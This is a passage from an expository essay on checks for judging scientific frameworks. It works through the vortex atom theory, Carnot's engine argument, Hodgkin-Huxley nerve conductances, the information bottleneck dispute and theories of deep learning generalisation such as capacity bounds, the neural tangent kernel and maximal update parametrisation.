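| Atoms last indefinitely | Vortices in a perfect fluid are permanent | Nobody proved that a ring keeps its shape |
| Each element emits light of particular colours | Each vortex vibrates at particular frequencies | Nobody could calculate the properties of even a hydrogen atom |
| There are many elements | Vortices can form different knots and links | Tait classified knots but made no lasting connection with chemistry |
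| Atoms form a limited number of bonds | At most six vortices can circle each other stably | This fitted the known gases, but it gave nitrogen only one bond |
| Gravity | Hollow vortices pulsate in the fluid | Hicks's version also implied a kind of matter that ordinary matter repels |

The vortex atom theory also conflicted with measurements of gases. Heating a gas at constant pressure takes more energy than heating it at constant volume. If a molecule shares its energy equally among f independent kinds of motion, the ratio of the two amounts is 1 + 2/f. Experiments on common gases gave about 1.41. A vortex can vibrate in endless ways, which helped explain spectra but makes f so large that the ratio falls almost to 1. Maxwell pointed this out in 1877. J. J. Thomson replied that energy isn't shared equally. The ordinary theory of gases also disagreed with the measurements, since it predicted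 1.33, and quantum theory later showed that equal sharing fails for vibrations.

The speed of sound was harder to explain away. In J. J. Thomson's version, vortex atoms move more slowly as the gas gets hotter. Osborne Reynolds objected in 1883 that sound should then also slow down, whereas experiments show that it speeds up. The Irish physicist George FitzGerald accepted the objection to simple rings but suggested that other kinds of vortex might avoid it.

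By then theorists could choose from many other kinds of vortex, including hollow rings, spheres and "sponges" of tangled vortices. FitzGerald thought so many fluid motions were possible that one of them was almost bound to explain the universe. The theory had lost the merit Maxwell saw in it. Kragh notes that it could have fitted any atomic weight for chlorine as easily as the real one, so it had begun to fail the check for trivial fit.

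Kelvin himself gave up the theory around 1887, by Kragh's estimate. After years of trying to prove that a vortex ring is stable, he concluded that it isn't. Helmholtz's theorem guarantees that the ring's rotation lasts, but the ring can still lose its shape. Kelvin also told an American physicist that he could not explain electrical, chemical or gravitational forces by fluid motion alone, and that he was abandoning the idea "with great regret".

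### A correct limit from a false theory of heat

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, found a correct limit on the efficiency of engines in 1824, although he argued from a false theory of heat. He treated heat as a fluid, caloric, that can't be created or destroyed. In his theory, an engine got work from caloric moving from a hot body to a cold one, as a mill gets work from falling water, and all the caloric reached the cold body.

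Carnot's argument uses a reversible engine, an ideal machine that can also run backwards and carry heat from cold to hot. Suppose it produces 40 joules of work from 100 joules of heat, and someone claims that another engine produces 50 joules from the same heat at the same temperatures. The better engine could drive the reversible one backwards. In Carnot's theory, all the heat would return to where it started and 10 joules of work would be left over. That would be perpetual motion, so no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same temperatures. The same argument applies to any two reversible engines, so the limit depends only on the temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or something else.

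By about 1850, physicists had accepted that an engine turns some of its heat into work, so less heat reaches the cold body than leaves the hot one. This changes the calculation:

| | Hot body | Cold body | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better engine, running forwards | Loses 100 | Gains 50 | Produces 50 |
| Reversible engine, running backwards | Gains 100 | Loses 60 | Uses 40 |
| Together | No change | Loses 10 | 10 left over |

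The energy now balances, so the impossibility of creating energy no longer rules out the better engine. Rudolf Clausius and Kelvin needed a new premise, now called the second law of thermodynamics. In one version, no machine can take heat from a single body and turn it all into work with no other effect. With that premise, Carnot's comparison of engines works without caloric, and his conclusion that only the temperatures matter still holds.

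In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 200 °C (473 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), the limit is 1 − 313/473, or about 34 percent. Of every 1,000 joules from the boiler, at most 338 become work and at least 662 reach the condenser.

Carnot was wrong to think that heat, as caloric, passes through an engine unchanged, but entropy does pass unchanged through a reversible engine. The entropy transferred is the heat divided by the temperature, which there is the same at both ends: 1,000/473 and 662/313 both come to about 2.11.

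### Does it matter that the facts came first?

Maxwell and Carnot both used false mechanisms to get lasting results. Maxwell's equations restated measured laws, apart from the term he added. Carnot relied on long experience that nobody could build a perpetual motion machine. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that vortex atoms failed for lack of established facts.

Physicists in 1867 knew plenty of facts about matter, including the gas laws, atomic weights and the spectra of many elements. But the equations of the vortex atom theory weren't based on these facts. They described a perfect fluid, which nobody had ever observed, and nobody could derive the known facts about atoms from them. The mathematician William Clifford complained at the time that this fluid was only a mathematical fiction. A young field can have plenty of good data that its new framework doesn't explain, so it is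 useful to check how many of the established facts follow from the framework's equations.

When Kelvin proposed his theory, some of the most useful facts were also unknown. Nobody had discovered the electron or found a formula for the visible lines of hydrogen that could be used to test the theory. Johann Balmer found a simple one in 1885, and Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom in 1913.

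There are good reasons not to make this a strict rule. Established facts can support more than one framework, as they supported both Maxwell's and Weber's. A rule that every part of a framework must restate a known result would also have excluded Maxwell's new term, which led to his most important prediction. These three famous cases were chosen because we know how they ended, so we can't tell from them how often frameworks built on established facts succeed.

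In Kelvin's defense, his theory also seems to have been a reasonable bet in 1867. It used proven mathematics, it had an impressive demonstration, and Maxwell admired it. The case against it was much stronger by the mid-1880s, after the objections about specific heats and sound. Van der Laan observes that when FitzGerald reviewed the theory in 1888, he spoke as if he were starting from scratch. Supporters often blamed the mathematics, which was difficult. Tait thought that a full analysis of two colliding rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations, and this excuse could protect the theory from criticism for just as long.

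Part of the problem was that Kelvin thought understanding something in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. Silliman explains that this view made vortex atoms attractive to Kelvin and kept him from fully accepting Maxwell's theory of light, because he couldn't make such a model of electromagnetism.

### What survived from the vortex atom

Kelvin's circulation theorem is still part of hydrodynamics. Tait began classifying knots because he wanted to know what forms vortex atoms could take, and his tables helped start knot theory. The later parts of his work on knots, from 1884 and 1885, don't mention vortex atoms. J. J. Thomson adapted his calculations of how vortices arrange themselves to his 1904 model of the atom, replacing the vortices with electrons. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman developed a theory of vortex rings in superfluids, which are real liquids that flow without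 friction, not the substance of atoms.

These by-products are a benefit, so the effort was not entirely wasted. But most of them were mathematical, and they would have been just as true if nobody had ever thought atoms were vortices. They are a better argument for funding research on fluids and knots than for believing a theory of matter. People could also keep working on the mathematics long after the physical idea had failed. Hicks published a paper on vortex rings passing through one another in 1923, ten years after Bohr had explained the hydrogen lines without vortices.

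## Check whether the framework's quantities can be measured

The fifth check is to identify a framework's central quantities, ask how each one can be measured, and see whether the result depends on arbitrary choices. An engineer could measure the temperatures in Carnot's argument with a thermometer, but nobody could measure the circulation of a vortex atom. Some dependence on arbitrary choices is harmless, as when switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes every temperature but not which of two bodies is hotter. It is a problem when an equally reasonable choice would make the reported effect disappear.

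### The conductances of a nerve fibre

A nerve impulse is a brief change in the voltage across a fibre's membrane that travels along the fibre. During an impulse, the voltage and the current affect each other, so it is hard to study either alone. The voltage clamp avoids this problem. As *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* describes it, the experimenter suddenly changes the voltage across the membrane of an isolated fibre and then holds it constant, so that the experimenter can record the current that flows at that voltage.

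Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, used the giant fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to take a long electrode inside it. At a constant voltage no current goes into charging the membrane, so the current that remains consists of moving ions. They compared fibres in sea water with fibres in a solution where choline replaced the sodium, which let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current. Dividing each current by the voltage that drives it gives a conductance:

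g_Na = I_Na / (V − V_Na)

V is the displacement of the voltage from its resting value, and V_Na is the displacement at which no net sodium current flows. When the voltage across the membrane dropped, the sodium conductance rose quickly and fell again, while the potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high. The total current through the membrane is:

I = C dV/dt + ḡ_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + ḡ_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + ḡ_L (V − V_L)

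The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. The constants ḡ_K and ḡ_Na are maximum conductances. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each maximum is available. Each variable follows an equation of the form dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β depend only on the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to the voltage clamp records and then calculated how an impulse would travel along an unclamped fibre. They tried different speeds until the calculated voltage returned to rest instead of growing without limit, which happened at 18.8 metres per second. They had not adjusted the equations to match the measured speed, and the result was about 11 percent below the 21.2 metres per second measured in the same fibre. The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the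 impulse and the right recovery time after it. However, they predicted too large an exchange of potassium ions, and Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain why.

The variable n is less certain than the measured conductance because its value depends on the power chosen for the equation. After a voltage change of 26 millivolts, the potassium conductance settled at 28 percent of its assumed maximum. Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power, which makes n 0.73. They said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, and the sixth would make n 0.81.

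Hodgkin and Huxley did have a picture of what n might mean. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that several charged particles would all have to move into place before ions could cross the membrane, so the conductance would rise after a delay. One particle moving back would be enough to stop the ions, so the conductance would fall without a delay. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this picture was probably wrong, and that the success of the equations was no evidence for it. They had already given up an earlier idea, that charged carriers move sodium across the membrane, because it implied a large outward current that they did not find in their recordings.

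According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, none of Hodgkin and Huxley's papers mentions ion channels. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* recounts that Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed the channels exist in 1976, and that Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallised a potassium channel in 1998. Biologists could fill in the mechanism decades later because measuring the conductances had never required knowing it.

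### Information theory after 1948

Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948. Its central quantity is the entropy of a source of messages:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Eight equally likely messages have an entropy of 3 bits. Engineers could calculate entropy because they knew the possible messages and could count how often each occurred. Mutual information here means the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another, whereas Myrvold calculates it for a single pair of findings.

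The theory soon spread to fields where nobody had a list of messages. In a magazine profile of Shannon, Liversidge (1987) mentions molecular biology, psychology, music, economics and landscape gardening. Bagno (1955), for example, applied the theory to economics in *The Communication Theory Model and Economics*. The psychologist George Miller described colleagues who used words such as "redundancy" and "channel capacity" in surprising contexts. In 1961, the engineer John Pierce called much of the work on psychology "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (quoted in Mind Hacks).

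Shannon had warned about this in a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon". Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* quotes his view that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Shannon was open to new applications, but he wanted people to understand the mathematics and its use in communication first, and then test each application by experiment, because whether a person behaves like an ideal decoder is a question of fact.

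The most lasting borrowing was in statistics. Solomon Kullback's 1959 book developed the divergence between two probability distributions, the same D that appears in the formula for free energy. The encyclopedia article *Information Theory* credits the book with many applications, including classification and pattern recognition. A statistician has to write down both distributions before comparing them, so others can repeat the calculation.

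An application to reaction times was less successful. In 1952 William Hick found that people's reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of possible signals, so going from two signals to four adds about as much time as going from four to eight. This suggested that the mind handles a fixed number of bits per second. But eight equally likely lights have an entropy of 3 bits whether they are far apart or almost impossible to tell apart, and people find the second case much harder. Duncan Luce objected more generally that information theory treats the alternatives as interchangeable, while people's choices depend on what the alternatives are.

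The logarithm isn't evidence for the theory either. *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* points out that psychologists wanted a function of probability that adds over independent events, and only a logarithm does this, because independent probabilities multiply. Researchers still use Hick's law to describe reaction times, but *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* says that applications of information theory in mathematical psychology declined within a couple of decades, partly because psychologists struggled to quantify how uncertain people feel.

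### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a precise account of what a good summary of data is, the information bottleneck. Tishby later applied it to deep learning, where it became one of several theories of why large networks do well on examples they have not seen. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the activity of one layer. The best representation minimises:

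I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much information the layer keeps about the input, and the second measures how much it keeps about the label. The number β sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the inputs are equally likely pictures of a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog, and the label is the species.

| What the layer keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Score when β = 2 |
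|---|---|---|---|
| Species and colour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Species only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer that keeps the species and discards the colour has the lowest score. If β were 0.5, the best layer would keep nothing.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities while training a network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The network had to learn a yes-or-no rule about the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits. Most of its neurons used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, the researchers divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

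The plots showed two phases, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called fitting and compression. During fitting, the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. During compression, which lasted thousands more passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each step from a random sample of the data. In their account, once the errors are small, the weights change mostly at random. They believed that compression was largely why the networks didn't overfit. They also concluded that interpreting single neurons could be meaningless, which would have been important advice for interpretability if their account had been right.

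### Why the answer is always 12 bits

The objection is that training such a network can't change how much information a layer has about the input, I(X;T). The network is deterministic and tanh never gives the same output for two different numbers, so different inputs almost always produce different activity. Sutter and colleagues use the same property in their proof about alignment maps. The exact activity therefore identifies the input, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is always log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is generally infinite.

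The measured value changes because of the bins. Suppose four inputs give one neuron the outputs −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 early in training, and −0.985, −0.965, 0.965 and 0.985 later, once the weights have grown.

| Number of bins | Bits early in training | Bits late in training | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | Compression |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | No change |

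The neuron distinguishes all four inputs at both times. With 30 bins, the later outputs share bins in pairs, so the neuron appears to lose one bit of information.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed the same thing in the original network. With bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic, information stayed at 12 bits in most layers and fell only in the smallest layers near the end of training. They also tried bins evenly spaced in each neuron's input instead of its output, and compression disappeared from most layers. The network doesn't use bins, so nothing in it favours one set over the other.

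They then tested the three main claims separately.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Networks fit first and compress later | Replace tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone | No compression in the ReLU layers |
| Compression makes networks do well on new data | Compare compression with errors on new data | Linear networks did well without compressing, and tanh networks with little data compressed but overfitted |
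| Random training steps cause compression | Use all the data at every step, which removes the randomness | The tanh networks still compressed |

The first result occurs because tanh pushes outputs towards −1 and 1 as the weights grow, which concentrates them in the outermost bins. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs spread over more bins.

Saxe and colleagues give another test for any proposed measure, which is to check whether it changes when the network's outputs stay the same. In a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, making the first weight ten times larger and the second ten times smaller leaves every output unchanged. But if researchers add a fixed amount of noise to the middle value to make the information finite, the rescaling raises the calculated information. Two networks that behave identically on every input therefore get different scores, so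 the score alone can't explain how well a network does on new data.

### What the experiments were tracking

The plots still showed something real. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) built networks that add a little random noise to each hidden neuron while they run. Because the noise is part of the network, the information is finite and can change. On handwritten digits, a network with a small amount of noise made about 50 errors, the same as without it.

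Even then, measurement was difficult. For one set of plots, the guarantee for their estimator required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the results.

A noisy version of the original tanh network did compress. Inputs with the same label moved close together until the noise made them hard to tell apart, and the information fell as these clusters tightened. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression disappeared and accuracy on new data was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent without the constraint. They concluded that compression may not cause good performance. They also found that the binned quantity tracks clustering in ordinary networks, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed clustering and described it as a loss of information.

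Someone who wants to study clustering can measure the distances between activities directly, which works better than the binned estimate in larger networks. In a network for handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron, but the estimate still stayed close to its maximum in every layer throughout training, because with so many neurons, nearly every image produced a different pattern of bins. The distances showed clear clustering in the later layers.

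### Tishby's reply and the position now

Tishby rejected the criticism and argued that proper estimates of the information show compression in ReLU networks too. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) partly supports him. It adjusts the bins to the range of activity at each point in training, and finds that fixed bins understate compression in ReLU networks. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a small network that uses a variant of ReLU and compresses, so Saxe and colleagues' tanh explanation does not cover every case.

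But a better estimator cannot settle the dispute, because the true information in a deterministic network is constant or infinite. Saxe and colleagues make this point with linear networks. After assuming a level of noise, they could calculate the information exactly, and they found no compression. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating the information in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile". *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the binned values depend more on the estimator and the data than on the true information, although they do reflect how activities are arranged.

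Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen part of the problem. They wrote in their 2017 paper that for deterministic functions, mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from an almost random one, and they proposed adding a little noise to fix this. But the result can depend on how much noise is added. In Goldfeld and colleagues' example with a single neuron, the information rises and then dips when the noise is small, but only rises when the noise is large. The choice of noise level is arbitrary unless the noise is part of the network itself, rather than added only for the analysis.

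Later work has moved towards systems where the quantity is well defined. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) studies networks whose neurons can take only a few values, so the bins match the actual values and the information can be computed exactly. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022) includes work on infinite collections of very wide networks alongside the 2017 paper. The bottleneck can also still be used as a training objective for networks with built-in noise, a possibility Saxe and colleagues expressly left open.

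The objection to the 2017 measurements is a mathematical result, so it still applies in 2026 to any deterministic model whose layers keep different inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues' proof suggests that this includes most language models. Anyone who reports compression in such a model should say where the noise or the bins come from, and repeat the measurement with bins half as wide and twice as wide.

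## Check whether its assumptions hold in the systems at issue: theories of deep learning

A correct theorem can still mislead a field if researchers apply it to a question it doesn't cover. The sixth check is to list a framework's mathematical assumptions and test whether the systems people care about satisfy them. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a good place to practise this because theorists have proposed several frameworks for it, and researchers can readily test their assumptions in experiments on networks.

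### What classical learning theory guarantees

Suppose a program learns to classify photographs from labelled examples. Its training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong. Classical statistical learning theory describes when training error is a reliable guide to true error. It assumes that the training examples and new photographs are independent draws from the same source.

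The answer depends on capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of classifiers can fit arbitrary labels. For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points on a plane in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row, but they can't split any set of four points in all 16 ways, so their capacity is 3. Capacity can be very different from the number of parameters. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the curves sin(αx) have one parameter and infinite capacity.

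For a class with capacity d and m training examples, the theory gives a uniform bound. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms:

gap between true and training error ≤ √(d / m)

The bound is uniform because it covers every classifier in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. For straight lines and 30,000 examples, it is 0.01, which is informative. For a network with a capacity of 1,000,000 and 50,000 examples, it is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 4.5 is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

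Sterkenburg and colleagues defend the theory's advice to use a simple class or accept a worse fit in exchange for simplicity, and they stress that this advice doesn't assume the world is simple. But a guarantee that holds for any source of data has to cover sources with nothing to learn. The theory therefore shows engineers which classes are safe on all data, but explaining why large networks do well on photographs and text is a different problem.

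### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much these questions differ. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, and made a copy in which every label was replaced with a random one. They trained standard networks on both versions with the same settings. The results below are without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). On the real labels, every network reached 100 percent training accuracy.

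| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

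Guessing would score 10 percent, so the networks had memorised the random labels without learning anything useful for new images. A larger Inception network memorised 95 percent of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than any of these networks had.

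The networks in this experiment fitted random labels, which a simple class could not have done. This counts against an earlier defence of the classical explanation, that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could express. Any bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples must hold for both the random and the real labels. The small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points on the random labels, so no such bound can be much lower than that, and none can explain its gap of 14 points on the real ones.

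Regularisation doesn't explain the difference either. Turning on two common techniques raised small Inception's test accuracy on real labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. In the one exception to the memorisation result, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises large weights.

The experiment doesn't refute the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds on all data, but a network can succeed without a guarantee. The experiment also doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the data or the trained network.

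The classical intuition was still a poor guide to large networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". In practice, test error often falls as networks grow, rises near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. A 2019 paper made the pattern famous and speculated about why it had been absent from the literature, but Wilson traces it back to at least 1989. The classical theory may have led researchers to overlook this anomaly in the early papers, although nobody has shown that it did.

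### Bounds that still work for large networks

Wilson accepts that capacity fails here but denies that deep learning needs a new theory of generalisation. He relies on bounds that are decades old. They give each possible classifier h a prior weight P(h), chosen before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. With n examples and probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

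One choice is to give a classifier that compresses to a file of C bits a weight of about 2^−C. The number of parameters then matters only through the size of the compressed file. For 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the bound works out as follows:

| What the file stores | Bits | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception's parameters, at 32 bits each | 52.8 million | 19.1 |
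| Random labels for 50,000 images | 166,000 | 1.07 |
| A network that compresses to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| A network that compresses to 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 0.08 |

A random choice among ten labels carries 3.32 bits, so a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't normally be compressed below about 166,000 bits. Its bound is correctly above 1, because it has learned nothing that generalises. A network trained on real labels may be much more compressible, so the same formula can distinguish the two networks, which a capacity bound cannot do.

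This works in practice too. Wilson cites a 2022 result that puts the true error on CIFAR-10 of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence. Researchers have since calculated informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters. He also reproduces the noisy-label results with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to neural networks.

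Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data also compress well. That is an assumption about the data that the theorem doesn't prove. What counts as simple also depends on the chosen encoding. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where a popular measure of simplicity, the norm of the solution, is misleading. The norm is supposed to be lower for simpler solutions. They fitted handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between examples. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 percent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

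Wilson states the assumption openly. He argues that natural data and trained networks tend to be compressible, and calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress better. His bounds can certify a particular network once someone has trained it and measured its compressed size. Predicting the result before training requires knowing how training works and what the data are like.

### A limit in which training can be solved

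Other theorists study training itself. The equations that describe it are usually too complicated to solve, but Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that they simplify as a network's layers become infinitely wide.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from n neurons, divided by √n, and training has to change it by 1. If each weight moves by 1/√n in the right direction, the changes add up to n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01 from a typical starting size of 1. Over such small distances, the output is almost a linear function of the weights θ:

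f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, and the gradient ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The output is still a non-linear function of the input x. The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant during training, so theorists can calculate the whole course of training in advance.

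With squared error, the network's error splits into independent patterns, and pattern i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where the kernel and the inputs determine λᵢ. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest λᵢ were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern, which is almost the same for every image, halves in 15 units of time, while the other two take 642 and 889. The network learns the strongest patterns first, and the weak ones are often noise, which is a reason to stop training early. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks with widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones followed the predicted path more closely.

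The infinite-width limit leaves out representation learning, in which a network develops new internal descriptions of its inputs. In Wilson's example, a network learns to judge which way a face is turned. Two faces at the same angle can have very different pixels, but the trained network can represent them similarly. He thinks this ability is largely what sets neural networks apart. In the limit, the activity of each hidden neuron barely changes during training, so the network keeps the representations it started with.

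In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues, including Jacot, conclude that this limit probably isn't the right one to study. They add that linearised networks often need more examples than real ones do.

By then the kernel had influenced research. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits it with a resurgence in the study of kernel regression. Some of that work may still apply to real systems, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) is close to linear. Anyone can check a given network by running the same inputs through it before and after training and comparing the hidden activity. Jacot and colleagues did a similar test on the kernel. After 200 training steps, it had grown noticeably in a network 500 neurons wide but hardly changed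 in one 10,000 wide.

### A limit that engineers can use

Dividing the output by n instead of √n gives a different limit. The n weight changes are now each divided by n, so to change the output by about 1, each weight has to move by about 1, which is as large as its starting size. Even an infinitely wide network then learns new representations. The maximal update parametrisation extends this idea to every layer. In a network with two hidden layers of width n, for example, it multiplies the first layer's learning rate (the size of each training step) by n, leaves the second layer's unchanged and divides the output layer's by n.

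With the new parametrisation, good settings stop depending on width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that with the usual parametrisation, the best learning rate for a simple network changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. With the new one, the best learning rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one that would be too expensive to tune.

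| Model tuned | Model trained with the same settings | Cost of tuning | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | Translation model, 40 million | Same as tuning the large model directly | Median score 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning |
| 13 million | BERT-large, 350 million | One training run of BERT-large | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with existing settings |
| 40 million | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 7% of a training run | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with original settings |

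Higher translation scores and lower losses are better. The GPT-3 result is the most impressive but the least controlled, because the comparison model mistakenly used a different attention mechanism and was trained at lower numerical precision. The translation result is more reliable because the researchers repeated the whole search 25 times for each method with equal computing budgets. Copying settings under the usual parametrisation made training diverge in both the translation and BERT experiments.

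Some settings don't transfer, including those that mainly control overfitting. Experiments showed transfer between networks of different depths, but no theory justified it. The explanation for transfer across widths is also incomplete. The small model must be wide enough to share its best settings with the large one, but narrow enough that the large one still performs better. *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why such a width exists. Simon and colleagues say that later studies have partly explained this, with evidence that a few statistics that largely determine the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows.

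No real network is infinitely wide, so neither limit's assumptions are literally true.

| | Neural tangent kernel | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Output divided by | √n | n |
| Movement of each weight when n = 10,000 | About 0.01 | About 1 |
| Internal representations | Almost fixed | Change during training |
| Can theorists solve the training equations? | Yes, for squared error | Only in special cases |
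| What it is good for | Exact predictions about nearly linear networks | Choosing settings for large models |

An idealisation is useful if it preserves what people want to explain or control, and experiments on finite networks can show whether it does. The kernel is easier to solve because it leaves out representation learning, so it is a poor guide to networks that depend on representation learning, however accurate its predictions are elsewhere.

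### Is a mechanics of learning emerging?

Simon and colleagues think these results belong to a larger theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe training mathematically, much as mechanics describes motion. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve simplified networks exactly, including linearised ones.
2. Limits such as infinite width reveal basic kinds of behaviour.
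3. Simple empirical laws describe overall quantities such as test loss.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate.
5. Different networks trained on different data often behave alike.

The best-known empirical laws are scaling laws, in which test loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the computing power used. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

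Another law concerns sharpness, the curvature of the training loss in its most curved direction. If the loss is a parabola with curvature s, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs, so the distance grows once s exceeds 2/η. When η is 0.02, that boundary is 100. A curvature of 90 gives a multiplier of −0.8, which shrinks the distance, and a curvature of 110 gives −1.2, which increases it. In experiments with three kinds of network, sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists can explain much of why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks. The experiments used all the data at every step, whereas engineers usually use random samples, so the result needs to be checked under that condition before anyone applies it to ordinary training.

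The fifth line of evidence is harder to assess. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that whether internal representations converge depends on how researchers measure similarity, so the claim that they converge has yet to pass the previous check.

They also require the finished theory to be fundamental (derived from the rules of training), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble about where it breaks down. All the examples below are mathematical, and intuitiveness and humility depend largely on how people present a theory, so the other four requirements separate the examples better.

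| Example | Fundamental? | Predictive? | Useful? | Comprehensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | Yes | Yes, for nearly linear networks | Somewhat, for example in tracing outputs to training data | No |
| Maximal update | Partly, since the success of transfer is only partly explained | Yes, for the best settings | Yes | No |
| Scaling laws | No | Yes, after fitting the exponents | Yes, in dividing up computing budgets | No |
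| Sharpness near 2/η | Partly | Yes, when training uses all the data at each step | Mainly to theorists | No |

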